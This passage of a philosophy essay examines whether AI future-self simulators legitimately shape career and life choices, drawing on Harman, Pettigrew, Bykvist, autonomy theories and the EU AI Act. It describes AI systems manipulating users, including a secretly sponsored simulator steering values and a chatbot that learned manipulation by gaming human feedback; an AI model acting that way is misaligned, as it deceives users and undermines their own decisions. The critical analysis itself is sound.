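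Harman's most disputed example concerns parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear. She argues that deaf adults and their parents can reasonably be glad that nobody changed them, but that parents deciding now should choose the implant. Elizabeth Barnes had criticised the view that deaf people's gladness is only an adaptive preference. Harman agrees that their gladness isn't misguided, but she doesn't think it shows that being deaf is as good as hearing. She acknowledges that her view is controversial, and Pettigrew rejects her analysis of the disability-rights literature. The example of the 14-year-old refutes the principle on its own.

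Harman thinks being glad of a choice is usually a sign that it was a good one, because people are often glad for the same reason the choice was right. Gladness stops being a good sign if it is unreasonable, or if it comes from misleading evidence, love for someone, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. After thirty years in medicine, a real doctor might well have colleagues she couldn't imagine never having met, and find it hard to picture herself as an engineer. An avatar that imitates her would report gladness that its user should discount for both reasons.

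When avatars from both paths say they are glad, their gladness gives the user no reason to choose either. Let M mean that medicine is the better choice for her, E that engineering is, and G that both avatars say they are glad. By Bayes' rule:

P(M | G) / P(E | G) = [P(G | M) / P(G | E)] × [P(M) / P(E)]

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had the model write only lives that turned out well, so both avatars will probably say they are glad, whichever career is really better. The fraction in square brackets is then 1, and the session should not change how likely the user thinks it is that medicine is the better choice.

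More honest avatars wouldn't change this. Suppose each future self has a 95% chance of being glad if she took the better career and an 80% chance if she took the worse one, and that the two results are independent. The probability that both are glad is 0.95 × 0.80 whichever career is better, so the fraction is still 1. The user would learn something only if the avatars disagreed, which can't happen in a simulator that shows only successes. If the doctor was glad and the engineer wasn't, the fraction would be (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.80 × 0.05), and the odds in favour of medicine would rise almost fivefold.

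If she instead follows the avatar that sounds more glad, she may make the worse choice, as Harman's example of Mary suggests. Mary has four children and is only just coping, and she knows that a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she had another child, she would be intensely glad of it, because she would love the child. If she decided against it, she would also be glad, but less intensely, because prudence doesn't arouse the same passion as love. Similarly, a doctor avatar who talks about a patient she saved may sound more glad than an engineer avatar who talks about having evenings free, even if engineering is the better choice.

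Pettigrew goes further than Harman and holds that the reasoning is always mistaken, because it relies on the wrong comparison. Someone who is glad she became a doctor is using a doctor's values to compare medicine with engineering. He thinks she should compare how much she values medicine as a doctor with how much she would have valued engineering as an engineer.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives the example of an unhappy parent. A person without children values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If she remains childless, she will keep those values. If she becomes a parent, she will value life as a parent at 12 and life without children at 8. She wants a child beforehand and is glad of it afterwards, but she then values her life at only 12, when she would have valued a childless life at 120 had she remained childless.

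An avatar of this parent could truthfully say that she wouldn't go back. The user would learn more by asking how good the avatar's life is, and then asking the avatar from the other path the same question. For an evening's plans, the avatar's preference usually agrees with a comparison of the two lives, and Harman's more forgiving view is good enough. The two can differ when a choice changes what the person values, and those are the choices people are most likely to consult a simulated future about.

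### Weighing earlier and later selves

Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose as if she were a group made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self in charge, like a chief executive. The value of an outcome is a weighted average of how much each self values it:

U(s) = Σᵢ αᵢ Uᵢ(s), where Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

V(a) = Σₛ p(s|a) U(s)

Here Uᵢ(s) is how much the self at time i, in outcome s, values that outcome, and αᵢ is the weight given to that self. The probabilities are the person's current beliefs. Each outcome includes only the selves who would exist in it, so the value of becoming a doctor doesn't depend on what the person would think of medicine if they had become an engineer.

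In his main example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values conservation work at 6 and will continue to do so if she chooses it. She values police work at only 2, but she knows that police officers tend to become more conformist, and that she would come to value it at 18. If λ is the total weight on her future self, the two careers are worth:

V(police) = 2(1 − λ) + 18λ = 2 + 16λ

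V(conservation) = 6

Police work is better than conservation if λ is above 1/4 and worse if it is below. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the value of police work from 3.6 to 10, even though neither job has changed.

Pettigrew thinks a person has some obligation to give weight to each of her past, present and future selves, unless she finds a self's values morally abhorrent, and that she may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for her. Beyond that, he sets no single correct weight, and she may give less to selves who share fewer of her memories, beliefs and values.

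Pettigrew gives a future self less weight the further its values are from the person's present ones. This matters when something is trying to change those values. With a fixed weight of 0.1 on her future self, Aneri should join the police if doing so would make her value the job at more than 42. Anyone who could make her fanatical enough about any career could then justify her choosing it, a result that the declining weight avoids.

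But a simulator can also change the weight itself. Hershfield and colleagues found that people who saw an aged image of themselves rated their future selves as more similar to them. Suppose a police avatar with Aneri's face and voice makes her feel closer to that future self, so she raises λ from 0.2 to 0.3. The value of police work rises from 5.2 to 6.8, which makes it the better choice, although she has learned nothing and values each job as she did before. Pettigrew accepts that many people have never settled how much their future selves should count. These people have no earlier weight to compare with the one they form while talking to an avatar. Asking Aneri to choose between hypothetical careers with stated future values, before and after the session, would at least show her that λ had changed.

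Pettigrew later turned this proposal into a test for nudges. A nudge is legitimate if the person's weighted values favour it both beforehand and afterwards. For the unhappy parent, with a weight of 1/4 on her future self, parenthood is worth 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, which is less than 120, so nobody should nudge her into it. A happier parent at first values parenthood at 8 and the childless life at 12, but later values parenthood at 128. With the same weights, parenthood is worth 38 to him, so the government may nudge him.

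The figures for the happier parent would be the same if the government had used subliminal messages. The test can rule out such messages only if it counts how much people value making their own decisions. Pettigrew notes that Thaler and Sunstein's test can do this if people report whether they are glad they were nudged into a choice, as well as whether they are glad of the choice. But the man who adopted after the government's secret campaign would say he was glad of both.

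### Letting each self judge its own life

Krister Bykvist gives a different answer in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007). Imagine someone who can teach philosophy in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. As a philosopher, he would feel neutral about his own life (0) and dislike the fiddler's (−2). As a fiddler, he would like the philosopher's life (6) but like his own more (8). Bykvist counts only the person's attitude to each life while living it. The fiddler's life is therefore better for him on this account, because 8 is higher than 0.

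This can overrule a preference that both selves share. Suppose the fiddler valued the philosopher's life at 8 and his own at 6, with everything else unchanged. He would then prefer the philosopher's life whichever he led. Bykvist still ranks the fiddler's life higher, because he would enjoy it while leading it (6) but would feel nothing much about the philosopher's life while leading that (0). The fiddler's 8 doesn't count, because on Bykvist's view how good a life is for someone depends on how he would feel about it while living it.

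If Aneri used the same rule, she would compare 18 with 6 and join the police. Pettigrew's formula gives the same answer when her future self has all the weight. Pettigrew objects to a related view because it makes changing one's values too easy. If Aneri would give up any value to get more of whatever she would then want, it is doubtful that she values anything now. Bykvist could reply that he is asking which life is better for her, and that she may have other reasons to stay loyal to her present values.

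Bykvist also makes two simplifying assumptions that limit his account here. He assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, so he doesn't deal with someone whose values change halfway through. He also considers only preferences that are already rational, autonomous and authentic. If a designer has used underhand means to make users love engineering, Bykvist's account doesn't let the designer appeal to that love without first showing that it is the users' own.

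### Four cases

The table shows whether each standard would count the woman's career preference as her own in four cases where a simulator influences her choice. In the first, it corrects her mistaken belief about what doctors earn, and she switches to engineering. In the second, it shows her a moving account of medicine that leaves out everything bad. In the third, it invents a new option, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering, which she takes and comes to love. In the fourth, it favours engineering because engineering firms secretly pay the provider.

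| Standard | Corrected error | Only the good side | Invented option | Secret sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She endorses it on reflection (Frankfurt) | Yes | Yes, if she is content with it | Yes | Yes, if she is content with it |
| She accepts it on learning its history (Christman) | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if she accepts that an AI devised it | Probably not |
| She hasn't just adapted to a lack of options (Elster) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the system hid other options |
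| She can answer for it to others (Westlund) | Yes | Only if it survives talking to real doctors | Yes | Possibly |
| She is glad of it years later | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |

By all the standards, her preference is still her own if it changed because an error was corrected, since the correction changed only her beliefs. Whether she is glad years later doesn't help distinguish the cases, because people tend to become attached to the lives they lead.

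The one-sided account of medicine gives her a false belief, but her preference can still meet Frankfurt's standard, because someone can be wholehearted and misinformed. Christman's and Westlund's standards do better because they expose her preference to the missing facts. Pettigrew's and Bykvist's calculations help only if they include the ways a medical career can go badly.

The invented option is less worrying than it may seem. People find careers through a friend's chance remark, and an idea that comes from a machine is just as much a person's own. Villiger points out in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that an option an AI suggests may not exist as described, just as a drug it designs may fail in the laboratory. The woman should therefore find out whether universities hire such professors and what training they need. If she does, and still wants the job, her love of it years later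 will be as much hers as a love of medicine would have been. That love wouldn't show that the AI knew her better than she knew herself, since she might have come to love medicine too.

The standards disagree most about the secret sponsor. Suppose the sponsored system makes the woman care more about status, as in the earlier example of steering. She ends up happier with her plan than she would have been after an honest session, but the plan is worse by her old values. Frankfurt would accept the result if she was wholehearted about it. Bykvist's comparison also favours it, unless his autonomy requirement rules it out. Under Pettigrew's formula, it is acceptable only if her later self gets more than half the weight. Only Christman's test directly addresses the problem, which is that she would probably have resisted the influence if she had known who was paying for it.

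If the provider names the sponsor at the start and she still prefers engineering a month later, Christman would have much less reason to object. Oshana might still object if the firm had real power over her, for example because it also paid her tuition.

### What the EU bans

European law treats such cases mainly as a question of harm. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits companies from selling or using some manipulative AI systems. The ban covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her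 or others. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission published guidelines on the Act's prohibitions in the same month. They don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission reads the law. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, even if the provider didn't intend it. Its seriousness depends on factors such as how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the person is. The Commission also recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did. Open persuasion that leaves people able to decide for themselves is allowed, and so is ordinary advertising that complies with other laws.

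The ban clearly doesn't cover correcting the woman's belief about doctors' pay, because the correction helps her make an informed decision. It also doesn't cover suggesting a new career, if the system describes that career honestly.

The one-sided account of medicine is less clear. A provider that tells users it shows only successful lives is probably persuading them lawfully. One that presents the same lives as realistic forecasts may be using a deceptive technique, but a regulator would still have to show that the technique changed decisions and was likely to cause significant harm. The regulator could test for changed decisions as the avatar experiment did, by comparing users with a control group, though this can't identify which users the avatars influenced.

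The secret sponsor comes closest to breaching the AI Act's ban. Hiding the payment is deceptive, and without the warmer memories some users would have chosen medicine. But a job in engineering isn't normally a significant harm. The ban would apply more clearly if the sponsor were a college whose expensive course left most students in debt and without work. EU consumer law also requires traders to make their commercial intent clear, so the provider could break that law without breaching the ban.

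The ban requires significant harm, so regulators would have difficulty using it to protect someone whom a system has secretly led into a life she enjoys, unless they counted the loss of her own decision as such a harm. Similarly, the man who adopted has no grounds for complaint under Thaler and Sunstein's test.
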